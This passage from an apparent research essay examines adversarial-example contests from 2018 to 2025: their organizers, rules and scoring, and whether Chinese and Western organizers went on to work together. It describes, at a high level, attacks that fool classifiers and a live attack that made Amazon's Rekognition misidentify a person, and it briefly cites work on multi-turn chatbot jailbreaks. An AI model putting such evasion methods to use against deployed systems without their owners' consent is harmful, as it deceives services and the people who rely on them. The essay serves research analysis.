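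The remaining talks covered topics outside the contest. In *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems*, Taori and Kamsetty showed how to make speech-recognition software transcribe a recording as a chosen phrase without access to the model's gradients. Their transcripts were 89.25% similar to the target phrase, and the altered recordings were 94.6% similar to the originals. KEEN called the two Berkeley speakers graduate students, but their biographies describe them as undergraduates. In *Weapons for Dog Fight*, Zhang, Shi and Dong of another Tencent laboratory discussed malware that evades machine-learning detectors. Baidu researcher Jia Yunhan demonstrated an attack on the sensors of self-driving cars, and a speaker from Clemson University gave the tenth talk.

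Speakers from Chinese companies and American universities therefore shared the program fairly evenly. None of CAAD's three directors is among the known speakers, though Taori and Kamsetty came from Song's university.

### The Shanghai final

The second CAAD CTF took place on October 24 in a Shanghai arts center, again with six teams. GeekPwn describes two stages but gives no rules for either. IYSWIM won, ahead of OWLET and TSAIL. IYSWIM's members were Cihang Xie of Johns Hopkins University and Yuxin Wu of Facebook, who also belonged to the team that won the online defense track.

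Yicai Global's *Chinese hackers crack Amazon code so that anyone can be Arnold Schwarzenegger*, a news report from the next day, reports that contestants had to make AI systems identify a spacecraft as a stone, missiles as "safe objects", and the event's host, Jiang Changjian, as Schwarzenegger. IYSWIM was the only team to complete all three tasks, and it fooled Amazon's system in 20 minutes. The other five teams made about 90 failed attempts between them.

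The second assignment was probably mistranslated. ImageNet's thousand categories include "missile" and "safe" (a strongbox), as well as "space shuttle" and "stone wall". So the first two assignments most likely used an ordinary ImageNet classifier, which the organizers or a rival team could have supplied, and only the third involved a company's product.

That product was the celebrity-recognition feature of Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service, which names any famous person it recognizes in a customer's picture. The service received a doctored picture and returned the wrong name. Yicai Global wrote that the team "broke into" the system, but nothing in either account suggests that anyone entered Amazon's computers or saw its code. Wu told Yicai Global that he had prepared with open-source code for FaceNet, a face-recognition system from Google, so this looks like another transfer attack.

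Neither account identifies who chose Amazon or Schwarzenegger, though Yicai Global's word "assignments" suggests that the organizers did. If the organizers named the actor in advance, the team carried out a true targeted attack on a system it couldn't inspect, which is much harder than trying many celebrities and presenting whichever one worked.

The scoring is also unclear. GeekPwn credited IYSWIM's victory to the Amazon demonstration but did not report how many points it earned. If the other five teams had failed at everything, the judges would have had little basis for placing OWLET second and TSAIL third, so either those teams completed some of the assignments or the first stage also counted. Neither account gives the number of attempts IYSWIM needed, any limit on how much it could change the picture, or the service's result for the unaltered picture. It is also unclear whether the team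 submitted an image file or put something in front of a camera.

GeekPwn and Yicai Global don't mention whether Amazon gave permission, received advance notice or responded. Permission seems unlikely, since GeekPwn publicized its famous partners and would have had good reason to name Amazon too. It may have informed the company privately. KEEN claimed in April 2018 that GeekPwn had "responsibly disclosed hundreds of critical security vulnerabilities", which normally means telling the maker first and allowing time for a fix. It is unknown whether GeekPwn did so here, but an audience in Shanghai saw the attack succeed.

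### Real products as targets

The best argument for attacking real products is that they make a more realistic test. Hou and Zhou wrote that black-box attacks always lose much of their strength against deployed models. The classifiers in Las Vegas were a poor substitute for such models, since at least one team had built its defense largely from published code that any rival could download. The contestants did not know Amazon's training data or safeguards, so a success there shows that attacks can transfer to models other than the research community's own.

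A contest could get much of this realism by asking a company to lend a copy of its system. But the company would decide what to expose, and could refuse or offer a version hardened for the contest. Researchers who test only willing companies may never learn about the careless ones.

The other attraction is public attention. Newspaper readers are more likely to care that software mistook a television host for Schwarzenegger than that a classifier mistook a missile for a strongbox. Yicai Global went on to discuss China's unstaffed shops and a KFC restaurant in Hangzhou where customers paid by smiling at a camera. GeekPwn wanted this kind of discussion, but it went well beyond the evidence, because software that names celebrities in pictures doesn't authorize payments, and a payment system may have checks that Rekognition lacked. A demonstration against the payment system itself would have supported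 the warning, but would have been much harder to justify without the owner's consent.

The lack of consent seems a fairly minor problem in the Amazon case. Jiang was on stage as the host, and neither account suggests that the attack exposed customers' data or interrupted the service. Cracking a bicycle-sharing app is more serious, since real customers depend on it. Still, an organizer who judges an attack harmless can't see inside the system, and the company suffers the harm if the organizer is wrong.

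Disclosure also works less well for classifiers than for ordinary software. A programmer who learns of a faulty line of code can correct it and send out an update. Amazon could have retrained its model on the doctored picture, but a slightly different picture might still have worked. Because adversarial examples transfer between models, the same method might also have fooled other companies' services, so the organizers should have warned those companies too. Private disclosure is still worthwhile, but companies need the method and a collection of examples, which takes more work than reporting a single bug.

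Reproducibility is a more serious objection. Xie and Wu's team released its CAAD defense, and two years later other researchers attacked the same network and found weaknesses its developers had missed. Nobody outside Amazon can test the Rekognition model of October 2018 this way, and the company could replace that model at any time without telling anyone. GeekPwn could have reduced the problem by publishing the original picture, the altered one and the service's answers to both. Other researchers could then at least have checked how large the change was and tried the picture on other systems.

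A stage show also doesn't measure much. One success proves that a system can fail, which is all a hacker needs to show, but an engineer also wants to know how often it fails. That rate can't be calculated from the figure of 90 failed attempts, because IYSWIM's own attempts are missing and some of the 90 may have involved the other assignments. GeekPwn's release doesn't mention the failures. In the Adversarial Vision Challenge, by contrast, failures lowered an attack's score, because an attack that found no adversarial example for a picture received the worst possible result for that picture.

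### Two traditions

The Las Vegas CTF combined features of benchmarks and hacking contests. Targeted attacks on hidden rival models came from the benchmark tradition, in which, as Brendel and colleagues put it, submitted models and attacks are "continuously pitted against each other". The audience, the time limit, the random draw and the judges naming an object on the spot are more typical of a hacking contest.

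The Amazon demonstration looks much more like GeekPwn's own work. It had a commercial target and a live attempt, and one success was enough to decide the result. GeekPwn also openly aimed to entertain. Huanqiu's announcement included a promise to make the event the most watchable "GeekGame" in history, and spectators can enjoy a demonstration using an actor's face more easily than a table of error rates.

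But the difference isn't simply between China and the West. The two people who fooled Amazon worked in American laboratories. Kurakin and Goodfellow had given a live demonstration on GeekPwn's stage in 2016, and MITRE's rules show that a hacking contest can require consent. The American directors may have liked the idea of targeting Amazon, or even suggested it.

The Shanghai task sheet, with its author and date, and messages between GeekPwn's staff and the three directors about possible targets would do much to settle who chose Amazon. Wu's remark about practicing with FaceNet is a small clue that the team expected a face-recognition task before the day of the contest. The directors had time to object if the organizers announced such a task weeks ahead, but they probably had no say if GeekPwn's staff chose Amazon at the last minute. If GeekPwn continued to prefer commercial targets in later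 contests without the American directors, that would suggest that the choice had been its own.

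## Later contests with Chinese and Western organizers

After CAAD 2018, Chinese and Western researchers kept meeting at adversarial example contests, mostly as contestants. A contest counts as jointly organized here if both sides could change its rules, targets or awards, and such contests are much harder to find. Two contests from 2018 and 2019 clearly don't qualify, because one had an all-Western committee and the other an all-Chinese one.

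### Two one-sided committees

The Adversarial Vision Challenge ran from July to November 2018, overlapping with CAAD. Kurakin helped organize it, but nobody on the committee worked in China. The proposal by Brendel and colleagues lists each organizer's job, information that is missing for CAAD. Brendel coordinated and designed the contest, Kurakin supplied test images and baseline methods and advised on the design, and the two founders of the contest platform crowdAI worked on the submission system. Goodfellow agreed to promote the contest on social media but wasn't an organizer.

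Contestants used Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories. Those writing attacks tried to find the smallest change that would fool a model, measured by L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. To score a defense, the organizers took the smallest successful change that any of the five best attacks had found for each photograph. The score was the median of these changes over all photographs. If the changes were 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.4 and 6 for five photographs, the defense would score 0.9.

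Like CAAD's all-or-nothing rule, this score lets attackers pool their successes. Kurakin was involved in both contests, which is weak evidence that he favored strict scoring and may have suggested it for CAAD. But Brendel's group in Tübingen had its own experience with benchmarks and could have devised the score without him.

The three tracks drew 352, 96 and 63 participants. Brendel and colleagues invited the three best teams in each track to describe their methods. Five of the chapter's coauthors were from Tsinghua, including Yinpeng Dong of TSAIL, so Tsinghua researchers did well in a contest whose rules no Chinese institution had helped write. The winning defenses were much stronger than the baselines against attackers who could only query them, but only slightly stronger against attackers with full access.

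A year later, the IJCAI-19 Alibaba Adversarial AI Challenge was held at IJCAI, a large international conference on artificial intelligence, with the same three tracks as CAAD. In contrast to the previous case, all three organizers listed by IJCAI (2019) worked for Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. Yuan He and Hui Xue came from its security side, and Yiting Wang led Tianchi, its contest platform. Contestants received 110,000 product photographs from online shopping, in 110 categories, and the organizers presented the contest as the first of its kind to use such images.

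Tianchi claimed 250,000 contestants from 93 countries and regions, and it had already run four contests with IJCAI. The conference and the contestants were international, but nobody outside Alibaba is known to have helped design the contest. Someone at IJCAI presumably accepted the finished proposal into the program, which is a much smaller role than writing the rules.

### The CVPR 2021 workshop

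He and Xue appeared again two years later, this time on a committee that included Americans. CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, held an online workshop on adversarial machine learning on June 19, 2021, with two contests alongside it. CVPR's *Workshop on Adversarial Machine Learning in Real-World Computer Vision Systems* (2021) lists six faculty organizers: Dawn Song of Berkeley, Bo Li of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, Jun Zhu and Hang Su of Tsinghua, and He and Xue of Alibaba.

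CAAD had listed both Song and Zhu as judges. Yash Sharma, whose team won CAAD's online contest overall, sat on the workshop's program committee, which normally reviews papers. Song opened the day, and the contest winners had an hour near the end for their talks and awards.

Su (2021) advertised the contests to vision researchers in *Call for Papers and Participation of challenges with $100K*. First place paid $20,000, second $10,000, third $5,000, fourth to sixth $3,000, and seventh to tenth $2,000. If each team in the last two groups received the full amount, one set of prizes totals $52,000, so each contest most likely had its own set, for a combined $104,000, close to the $100K in the title. The top 20 teams also got a fast track in Alibaba's campus recruitment for security jobs.

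### Attacking published defenses

One of the two contests asked for white-box attacks on defenses that researchers had already published. According to *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021), stronger attacks soon broke most new defenses, which made it hard to tell whether the field was progressing. The organizers wanted attacks that would measure progress more reliably. They targeted only adversarially trained models, because these were the best defenses available, gave the same answer every time and had gradients that an attack could compute.

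The contest had three stages. In the first, every team could attack 15 known models. The best 100 teams moved on to 15 secret models, and the best 20 then attacked the same secret models using ten times as many images. Most of the models classified CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and attacks on them had a perturbation budget of 8. The others classified ImageNet photographs, for which the budget was 4, an eighth of what CAAD had allowed.

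The contest also limited each attack to an average of 100 gradient calculations and 200 model runs per image, and the whole job had to finish within three hours on one graphics processor. An attack's score was the share of images that a model got wrong, averaged over all 15 models. An average was less misleading here than in the NIPS 2017 contest because every attack faced the same models and weak entries couldn't inflate anyone's score.

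More than 1,600 teams took part. The top six finished almost level:

| Place | Team | Institutions | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | green hand | University of Electronic Science and Technology of China | 51.104 |
| 2 | UM-SIAT | University of Macau, Chinese Academy of Sciences | 50.961 |
| 3 | S3L | ShanghaiTech University | 50.955 |
| 4 | BorderLine | Huazhong University of Science and Technology | 50.895 |
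| 5 | Kanra | Indiana University, University of Wisconsin–Madison | 50.888 |
| 6 | BalaBala2020 | Chinese University of Hong Kong | 50.887 |

The final tested 15 models on 10,000 images each, for a total of 150,000 combinations of model and image. Fifth place beat sixth by about one or two combinations.

The S3L team said the scores were tight because about half of the images were easy to attack and about 40% were nearly impossible, which left teams competing over the remaining 10%. The winners therefore gave up early on images that looked hopeless and used the computation this saved on the rest. They also took large steps at first and smaller ones later.

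In BorderLine's tests, most of the improvement came from a published method for choosing varied starting points, which raised the opening-stage score from 46.18 with plain projected gradient descent to 51.76. Everything the team added afterwards, including its own new method, raised the score by only another 0.64 points. c0ldstudy, whose team came 38th with 47.11, suspected in *CVPR Competition 6 Summary* that most of the leading entries differed mainly in their parameters and a few tricks, and the scores support this.

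*Adaptive Auto Attack* came out of the same contest. On one strong CIFAR-10 defense, it needed about a sixth as many gradient computations as AutoAttack, according to *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022). The organizers also turned the best five entries into a public benchmark, where anyone could upload a new attack or defense.

The choice of secret targets is more awkward. Seven of the 15 were the Tsinghua group's own models, and five of those came from a single paper. Models that one group trains in similar ways probably share weaknesses, so an attack that happened to suit them would have had an advantage in a third of the score. No Tsinghua team finished in the top six, so there's no sign that this helped the organizers' colleagues. It does suggest that somebody at Tsinghua picked the targets. (The other eight included a network by Xie and colleagues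 from the same work as CAAD's winning defense, and one that Sharma had helped to develop.)

### Altering photographs without a fixed limit

In the other contest, teams could change ImageNet photographs as much as they liked, provided people could still recognize what was in them. Su's call described it as the world's first online contest with no limit on the size of the change. Google Brain had announced a contest without such a limit in September 2018 (Brown and Olsson, 2018, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*), so the claim is wrong unless it depends on some narrow definition.

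Without a limit, an attacker could simply replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat. The scoring therefore had to measure how much of the original remained. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, give the formula for the first two stages, which a computer scored:

score = 100 · S · √(1 − F/200) · √(1 − 2(L − 0.2))

S is the share of altered photographs that fooled the target models. F is the Fréchet inception distance, capped at 200, which compares the statistics of the whole altered set with those of the originals. L compares each photograph with its own original, using features a neural network extracts from both. The organizers treated any L below 0.2 as 0.2 and above 0.7 as 0.7, so very small differences did not lower the score. A team with S = 0.8, F = 38 and L = 0.3 would score 100 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.894, or about 64.

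Contestants didn't know the target models, so they needed attacks that transferred between models, as in CAAD. The organizers replaced all three targets after the first stage, which penalized teams that had tuned their attacks to the old ones.

People judged the final, on 5,000 new photographs. Five of them compared each successful attack with its original. A majority decided whether the picture still showed the same thing, and if it didn't, the attack earned nothing. Otherwise it earned points according to the average of five grades for image quality. The final score therefore equals 1,000 times the success rate times the average quality out of 5, counting pictures that had changed their meaning as zero. Chen and colleagues give two of these three numbers for four of the top five teams, and the third follows from them:

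| Place | Team | Final score | Success rate | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AdvRandom | 2,210 | about 78% | 2.85 |
| 2 | GoodAdv | 2,114 | about 92% | 2.3 |
| 4 | Advers | 1,816 | 95.5% | about 1.9 |
| 5 | fangzheng00 | 1,805 | 78.4% | about 2.3 |

AdvRandom had the lowest success rate of the four but won because its pictures looked best. The report attributes GoodAdv's second place to good visual quality, but by these numbers its pictures were no better than the fifth-placed team's. GoodAdv finished higher because more of its pictures fooled the models.

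AdvRandom, a mixed team from Peking University and the University of Waterloo in Canada, won the contest, which had no fixed perturbation limit, by choosing a limit for each photograph. It tried seven limits from 4 to 64, starting with the smallest and moving up until the picture also fooled a second set of classifiers kept for checking. The attack combined momentum, smoothed gradients and random resizing, all familiar from CAAD. Advers used a limit of 32 for every photograph, and fangzheng00, a team from a Chinese military university, used 16.

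GoodAdv used the less familiar method of changing the photograph's frequencies instead of its pixels. It made most of the changes in the fine detail, where people are less likely to notice them.

Two members of the Tsinghua team GoodAdv, Xiao Yang and Wenzhao Xiang, also seem to have been organizers, which is a more serious problem than the scoring. Both reports list the organizers first among their authors, followed by the winning teams in order of finish, and Yang and Xiang appear in the first group. GoodAdv's second place was worth $10,000, and it isn't known whether the team accepted the money. The Adversarial Vision Challenge had barred staff from two of its organizers' institutions from winning prizes, but no such rule is known for this contest.

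This looks worse than Zhu's position at CAAD, where a computer did nearly all the scoring. Here the ten best teams of the second stage reached the final automatically, but experts from the organizing committee recommended ten more. They chose from places 11 to 30 according to one passage of the report, and from 11 to 50 according to another. GoodAdv may have qualified on its score alone.

### Who ran the CVPR contests

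The workshop's committee was plainly mixed. Descriptions of who ran the contests disagree:

| Source | Organizers of the contests |
|---|---|
| Su's call, March 2021 | Tsinghua, University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, Alibaba Security |
| c0ldstudy | Tsinghua and the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign |
| Dong and colleagues, October 2021 | TSAIL and Alibaba Security |
| *Adaptive Auto Attack*, 2022 | Alibaba Group and Tsinghua |

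None of the four mentions Berkeley. The announcement mentions Illinois, but the report does not, and it has no authors from either university.

Su may have named Illinois because Li was helping to run the workshop, and c0ldstudy may have copied the name from the contest's website. Alternatively, Illinois may have contributed something that the report left out.

The contests' infrastructure and branding both suggest a Chinese origin. Tianchi hosted the two contests, and the one on published defenses ran on ARES, Tsinghua's software for testing robustness. In the talk slides *Adversarially Robust Machine Learning*, Pang presents the contests as round six of the Security AI Challenger Program and adds in Chinese that a top conference would help raise the program's profile. Round four, a contest on fooling object detectors, was held at a different conference, CIKM 2020. *DetDak* (FenHua, 2020)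 describes an entry in that round that placed 7th out of 1,701.

Song and Li put their names to a workshop that advertised the contests. They presumably saw a description beforehand and could have refused to host them, which gave them real power over the venue. But if they had refused, Alibaba could have taken round six to another conference with the same rules, targets and prizes. A mixed workshop committee therefore doesn't make a contest it hosts jointly organized, unless the Western members could also change the contest itself.

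Chen and colleagues don't explain which "organizing committee" recommended the ten extra finalists. If it was the workshop's committee, Song and Li may have had a vote on who reached the final, and the contest on altering photographs would count as jointly organized. An email in which either of them commented on a draft of the rules would also be enough. Without such evidence, it is most likely that Tsinghua and Alibaba made the decisions.

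### GeekPwn after 2018

GeekPwn repeated CAAD. Huanqiu's *GeekPwn2019打响极客下一战,剑指产业互联网安全* (2019), a preview of the October 24, 2019 event in Shanghai, describes three CAAD contests: a live image contest, a speech recognition contest, and an "invisibility" challenge in which contestants hid people from a camera. The contestants came from Tsinghua, Zhejiang University, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tencent.

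The 2019 preview names no advisers or judges for CAAD. A year earlier, Huanqiu (2018) had emphasized the involvement of Google Brain, Berkeley and three well-known researchers, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Song. The preview does credit other partners, including Tencent for helping to run a cloud-security contest and the robot maker UBTech for helping to run another, so GeekPwn would probably have mentioned any of the three researchers who were still involved.

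TSAIL won the image contest with 229.77 points, according to live coverage on the Kanxue forum, a Chinese site for security researchers. The contest had non-targeted, targeted and face-recognition rounds. In the last round, TSAIL got a classifier to identify the event's host, the football commentator Huang Jianxiang, as "Ivanka", presumably Ivanka Trump. The classifier's confidence was very low, but the rules counted the attack as a success.

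This was much the same stunt as the Schwarzenegger attack of 2018, but GeekPwn staged it without any known American adviser. That makes it more likely that the 2018 idea was also GeekPwn's own. The coverage doesn't identify the face-recognition system, so it is unclear whether GeekPwn again chose a commercial service.

In the invisibility challenge, three teams printed patterns on sheets of paper, which audience members held to their chests. YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, then failed to detect the people holding them. YOLOv3 is public software, so this attack did not raise the questions about consent that the Amazon attack had. Contestants also broke into routers, phones and speakers that day, and according to the coverage, the organizers would report the flaws to the manufacturers.

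GeekPwn has since become GeekCon, and it is unknown whether CAAD continued after 2019.

### Contests since 2022

Chinese and Western researchers continued to organize workshops together at CVPR. *The 3rd Workshop of Adversarial Machine Learning on Computer Vision*, from 2023, lists 14 organizers, including Aishan Liu and Xianglong Liu of Beihang University in Beijing, Song, Alan Yuille of Johns Hopkins, Philip Torr of Oxford, and Cihang Xie, who had been on the winning team in CAAD's defense track. The listing doesn't include a contest, and given the 2021 case, it would be a mistake to assume that the workshop's organizers ran any contest held alongside it.

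Two other recent contests had international features, but neither contest's organizing committee is well documented. AADD-2025's *1st Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* (2025), on an Italian university's website, announces a contest in fooling software that detects AI-generated media. A team from the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences won. As at the Adversarial Vision Challenge, Chinese researchers did well in a contest with a European host, but their success is not evidence of who wrote the rules.

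PRNewswire's *The Global AI Defense Challenge 2024 Launched with Over $75,000 in Prizes* (2024) names three hosts: the China Society of Image and Graphics, the Chinese company Ant Group, and the Greater China branch of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body headquartered in the United States. A regional branch is weak evidence of Western involvement. The tasks were protecting image generators and detecting forged financial certificates, which only partly concern adversarial examples.

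It is unclear whether Chinese and Western organizers have jointly run a contest on attacking vision or multimodal foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that have replaced many of the classifiers described here. The table covers only contests with enough documentation to apply the test.

| Contest | Committee | Host | Task and rules | Prizes | Jointly organized? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
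| Adversarial Vision Challenge, 2018 | Tübingen, Google Brain, Penn State, EPFL | NeurIPS and crowdAI | Smallest change that fools a model; up to 1,000 queries per image | Cloud-computing credits | No, all Western |
| IJCAI-19 Alibaba challenge, 2019 | Alibaba | IJCAI and Tianchi | Attack and defense on product photographs | Unknown | No, all Chinese |
| CAAD 2019 | GeekPwn; no known Western adviser | GeekPwn, Shanghai | Live attacks on image, face and speech recognition and on a person detector | Unknown | Probably not |
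| CVPR 2021, published defenses | Tsinghua and Alibaba; Illinois in the announcement only | CVPR workshop and Tianchi | White-box attacks on 15 secret models; budgets of 8 and 4 | Probably $52,000 | Unproven, probably not |
| CVPR 2021, altered photographs | The same | CVPR workshop and Tianchi | Transfer attacks with no fixed budget; people judged the final | Probably $52,000 | Unproven, depends on who chose the finalists |

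## Whether the organizers went on to work together

CAAD's American and Chinese organizers are known to have worked together only once more, when Dawn Song and Jun Zhu sat on the same committee for the CVPR 2021 workshop on adversarial machine learning. No research paper by Zhu with Kurakin, Goodfellow or Song is known from after the contest, and there is no sign that any of the three Americans worked with KEEN again.

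### What counts as follow-on collaboration

Follow-on collaboration here means work that Chinese and Western organizers did together after a contest, beyond what the contest required. Judging the final round doesn't count, nor does a project the same people finished before the contest began. The forms below are listed from least to most contact and commitment.

| Form | What the two sides have to do | Found for CAAD's organizers |
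|---|---|---|
| Reusing published code | Nothing together | Yes, mostly by contestants |
| Co-signing a contest report | Each describe their own part | Two reports, neither about CAAD |
| Sharing a committee | Agree on a program and speakers | Song and Zhu, 2021 |
| Writing a research paper | Agree on a question, a method and conclusions | None |
| A lasting agreement between institutions | Commit money, staff or students for years | None |

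Reusing code is weak evidence of collaboration because it requires no contact. In the first stage of the 2021 contest on published defenses, Dong and colleagues had teams attack models by researchers such as Aleksander Madry and Dan Hendrycks, who didn't need to know about it. CAAD's entrants used the code from the NIPS 2017 contest, which also required no contact.

Coauthoring a contest report is weak evidence of collaboration, because authorship is often part of the prize. Members of the best teams became coauthors of the Adversarial Vision Challenge report by Brendel and colleagues. Of the 23 people who signed the NIPS 2017 report by Kurakin and colleagues, only three worked at Google Brain, and the rest belonged to leading teams. A contestant can write two pages about a defense, send them to the organizers and have no further contact with them.

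Neither report shows that CAAD led its organizers to work together. The NIPS 2017 report, which lists Kurakin, Goodfellow and Zhu as authors, dates from the same year as CAAD, but it was public by early April 2018, before KEEN announced the contest. The Adversarial Vision Challenge report came out after CAAD, in 2020, and lists Kurakin and Yinpeng Dong of Zhu's group as authors. But Dong was included as a contestant in that challenge, which was separate from CAAD, and would have been included even if CAAD had never taken place.

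### The publication records

The best place to look for joint papers is dblp, a free computer science bibliography that lists each researcher's publications with all their coauthors. As of June 2025, its page for Alexey Kurakin lists 33 entries from 2019 on. Many are preprint and published versions of the same work, and merging those leaves 19 works. None has Zhu, Song, Wang Haibing or a known member of Zhu's group as a coauthor. Goodfellow coauthored two.

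dblp's *Jun Zhu 0001* runs to January 2026. Its journal and conference papers from 2021 on, and its preprints from 2022 on, include nothing with Kurakin, Goodfellow, Song or Wang.

Together the two lists nearly rule out a paper by Kurakin and Zhu. They are weaker evidence against one by Zhu with Song or Goodfellow between late 2018 and 2020. Zhu's students could also have written papers with any of the Americans without him. Song's publications are especially hard to check, because *Dawn Song*, a page on the bibliography site csauthors, credits Song with at least 405 papers by 2024.

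The bibliography also has errors. Kurakin's list is missing the 2020 book chapter on the Adversarial Vision Challenge, so it could be missing another chapter too. Shared names are a worse problem. dblp has separate entries for the Tsinghua professor and twelve other people called Jun Zhu, but the professor's entry still includes a 2024 article on recycling construction waste that is almost certainly someone else's. One of his papers could just as easily be listed under another Jun Zhu.

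A dblp search is a very weak test for KEEN, because a company that looks for security flaws has little reason to publish academic papers. If KEEN had worked with Song's laboratory after 2018, the results would more likely have been private bug reports, talks or internships, which dblp doesn't record.

Even so, the method can detect collaboration between contest organizers, as it does in two other cases. One is *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which appeared in February 2019, three months after the Adversarial Vision Challenge ended. Its nine authors include Kurakin, Wieland Brendel, Jonas Rauber and Nicolas Papernot, who were half of that contest's organizers. The contest proposal is the only earlier work by Kurakin with Brendel and Rauber that dblp lists, so the contest may well have brought the group together, although Kurakin had already written with Papernot. All four worked at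 Western institutions.

The other case is entirely Chinese. After the two contests of 2021, the Tsinghua and Alibaba organizers kept publishing together. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, list ten authors, and eight of them had helped organize those contests. A ninth, Chang Liu, has the same name as a member of GoodAdv, the Tsinghua team that came second in one of them. Zhu's entries in dblp include five works with Yuan He or Hui Xue of Alibaba:

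| First listed | Subject | Alibaba organizers among the authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Masks that hide a face from recognition software | Xue |
| 2023 | Making objects invisible to detectors | He, Xue |
| 2023 | Robustness of image classifiers | He, Xue |
| 2024 | Getting chatbots to break their rules over several turns | Xue |
| 2025 | Safer answers from language models | Xue |

The partnership continued for at least four years after the contests and moved from images to language models when the field did. No similar follow-on collaboration is known between the American and Chinese organizers of CAAD.

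Tsinghua and Alibaba may have run the contests together because they were already partners, rather than becoming partners through the contests. The face-mask paper appeared at a conference in the same year as the contests, so the research for it probably began before or during them.

### Workshop committees

A shared committee is better evidence than a shared contest report, but it varies a great deal in what it involves. Some members spend months choosing papers and chasing speakers, while others lend their names. Four workshops on adversarial machine learning give an idea of who kept meeting whom:

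| Workshop | From CAAD's committee | Others from Zhu's group |
|---|---|---|
| CVPR, June 2021 | Song, Zhu | Hang Su, Dong, Qi-An Fu |
| ICML, July 2021 | Nobody | Su, Dong, Tianyu Pang |
| ICML, 2022 | Nobody | Nobody |
| CVPR, 2023 | Song | Nobody |

The CVPR 2021 workshop is the only one with CAAD organizers from both the Chinese and Western sides. They must have started planning by January 15, 2021, when registration for the contests opened, a little over two years after CAAD's final.

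Song and Zhu may have had little to do with each other even then. Su sent out the call for papers, and the contact address on it belonged to Bo Li of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. CVPR's schedule shows Song opening the day but lists no talk by Zhu. Su, Li and the students probably did most of the work, and none of them is known to have helped organize CAAD.

A month later, ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, hosted a workshop called *A Blessing in Disguise*. Su, Dong and colleagues put together its committee of twelve, which was even more mixed. Su, Dong and Pang came from Zhu's group, and the Western members included Li, Hendrycks, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, and Francesco Croce, who helped build the RobustBench ranking. The committee did not include Kurakin, Goodfellow, Song, Zhu or Wang.

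Zhu's group didn't need CAAD's directors to find Western partners in 2021. It seems more likely to have found them through published research. Three of the ICML organizers, Hendrycks, Leslie Rice and Eric Wong, had developed defenses that the Tsinghua group was using that spring as targets in its own contest. Using those defenses is weak evidence of collaboration, but it shows that the group knew their work, which would be a good reason to invite them onto a committee.

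These committees didn't stay together. The 2022 ICML workshop on the subject, *New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning*, had seven organizers, including Liu and Chen, and only Wong had been on the committee the year before. Song was still working with Chinese colleagues in 2023, though with different ones. Song organized that year's CVPR workshop with the researchers from Beihang and Xinyun Chen, who had been a student organizer from Berkeley in 2021, but nobody from Zhu's group was on the committee.

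### Goodfellow's next contest

On September 13, 2018, while CAAD was still running, Google Brain announced the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge. The challenge shows whom Goodfellow chose to work with on a contest at about that time, though it can't be a consequence of CAAD. Brown and Olsson name a team of six, five from Google (including Goodfellow) and Paul Christiano from OpenAI. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* thanks Kurakin for help with early versions of the dataset, but its acknowledgments don't mention Song, Zhu, his students or anyone at KEEN.

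The plan was very different from CAAD's. A defense had to decide whether a picture showed a bird or a bicycle, or decline to answer. Attackers had full access to the defense, including its code and trained model. They could submit any picture, provided that every human judge agreed on which of the two it showed, and a single confident mistake was enough to break the defense.

The organizers required each defense to answer on at least 80% of a secret set of ordinary pictures, because a defense that never answered would be impossible to break. It could decline to answer on any number of an attacker's pictures. A review board would choose promising defenses and offer a small prize for breaking each one. The first defense to go unbroken for 90 days would win half of the prize pool.

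This took CAAD's all-or-nothing rule much further. Attackers had three months, and a defense lost the main prize if a single attack succeeded, whereas in CAAD it would have lost only one photograph.

The organizers published the draft rules on GitHub and asked for comments, so anyone on CAAD's committee could have joined in. The paper contrasts its rules with those of earlier contests, using the NIPS 2017 contest as its example. It doesn't mention CAAD, although GeekPwn then listed Goodfellow as one of its directors. He may have seen no reason to cite a contest with nearly the same rules as the one before it, or CAAD may not have taken up much of his time.

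### Do joint contests build research ties?

People who favor joint contests often hope that organizers who settle rules and disputes together will come to trust each other, or learn what the other side is good at, and then take on projects they wouldn't otherwise have attempted. For this to be true of CAAD, its organizers must have actually worked together and gained something from doing so that they lacked before, and later work must have depended on what they gained.

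The evidence that the organizers worked together is only moderate. If the American directors only approved a revised copy of their old rules, the two sides had little chance to build trust.

It is even harder to show that they formed a new relationship, because most of the ties already existed. The NIPS 2017 contest had connected the American directors with Zhu's group, as the closing program by Kurakin and colleagues shows, and two of the directors had appeared at GeekPwn before that. *Dawn Song*, a profile on the ranking site AcademicInfluence, lists Tsinghua as the university where Song earned a first degree, though that is a tie to the university rather than to Zhu. Zhu had earlier been at Carnegie Mellon.

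Running something with someone is a much stronger tie than knowing them from a conference, so a contest could still strengthen ties between people who had already met. If that had happened, the later record should show some change, but the only change it shows is one workshop committee.

The only new relationships CAAD could have created were between KEEN and Song's laboratory, and perhaps between KEEN and Zhu's laboratory, TSAIL. TSAIL returned to GeekPwn as a contestant in 2019 and won the image contest, so that link, between two Chinese groups, lasted at least a year. Two students from Song's university spoke at GeekPwn's Las Vegas event, but there is no known contact with the American side after 2018.

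The CVPR 2021 committee is the only later work that might have depended on CAAD, but it might also have formed without CAAD. Song and Zhu were both prominent in a fairly small field and had been connected through the NIPS 2017 contest, and Su and Li seem to have done most of the organizing. An account by any of the four of how the committee formed would be better evidence than all the lists of names.

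### How much the missing papers prove

An absence of joint papers counts against the argument only if such papers were likely in the first place. National totals of US–China papers are a poor guide to that likelihood because they don't show how often a given pair of researchers writes together. A better comparison is with Western specialists in the same field who had no role in CAAD.

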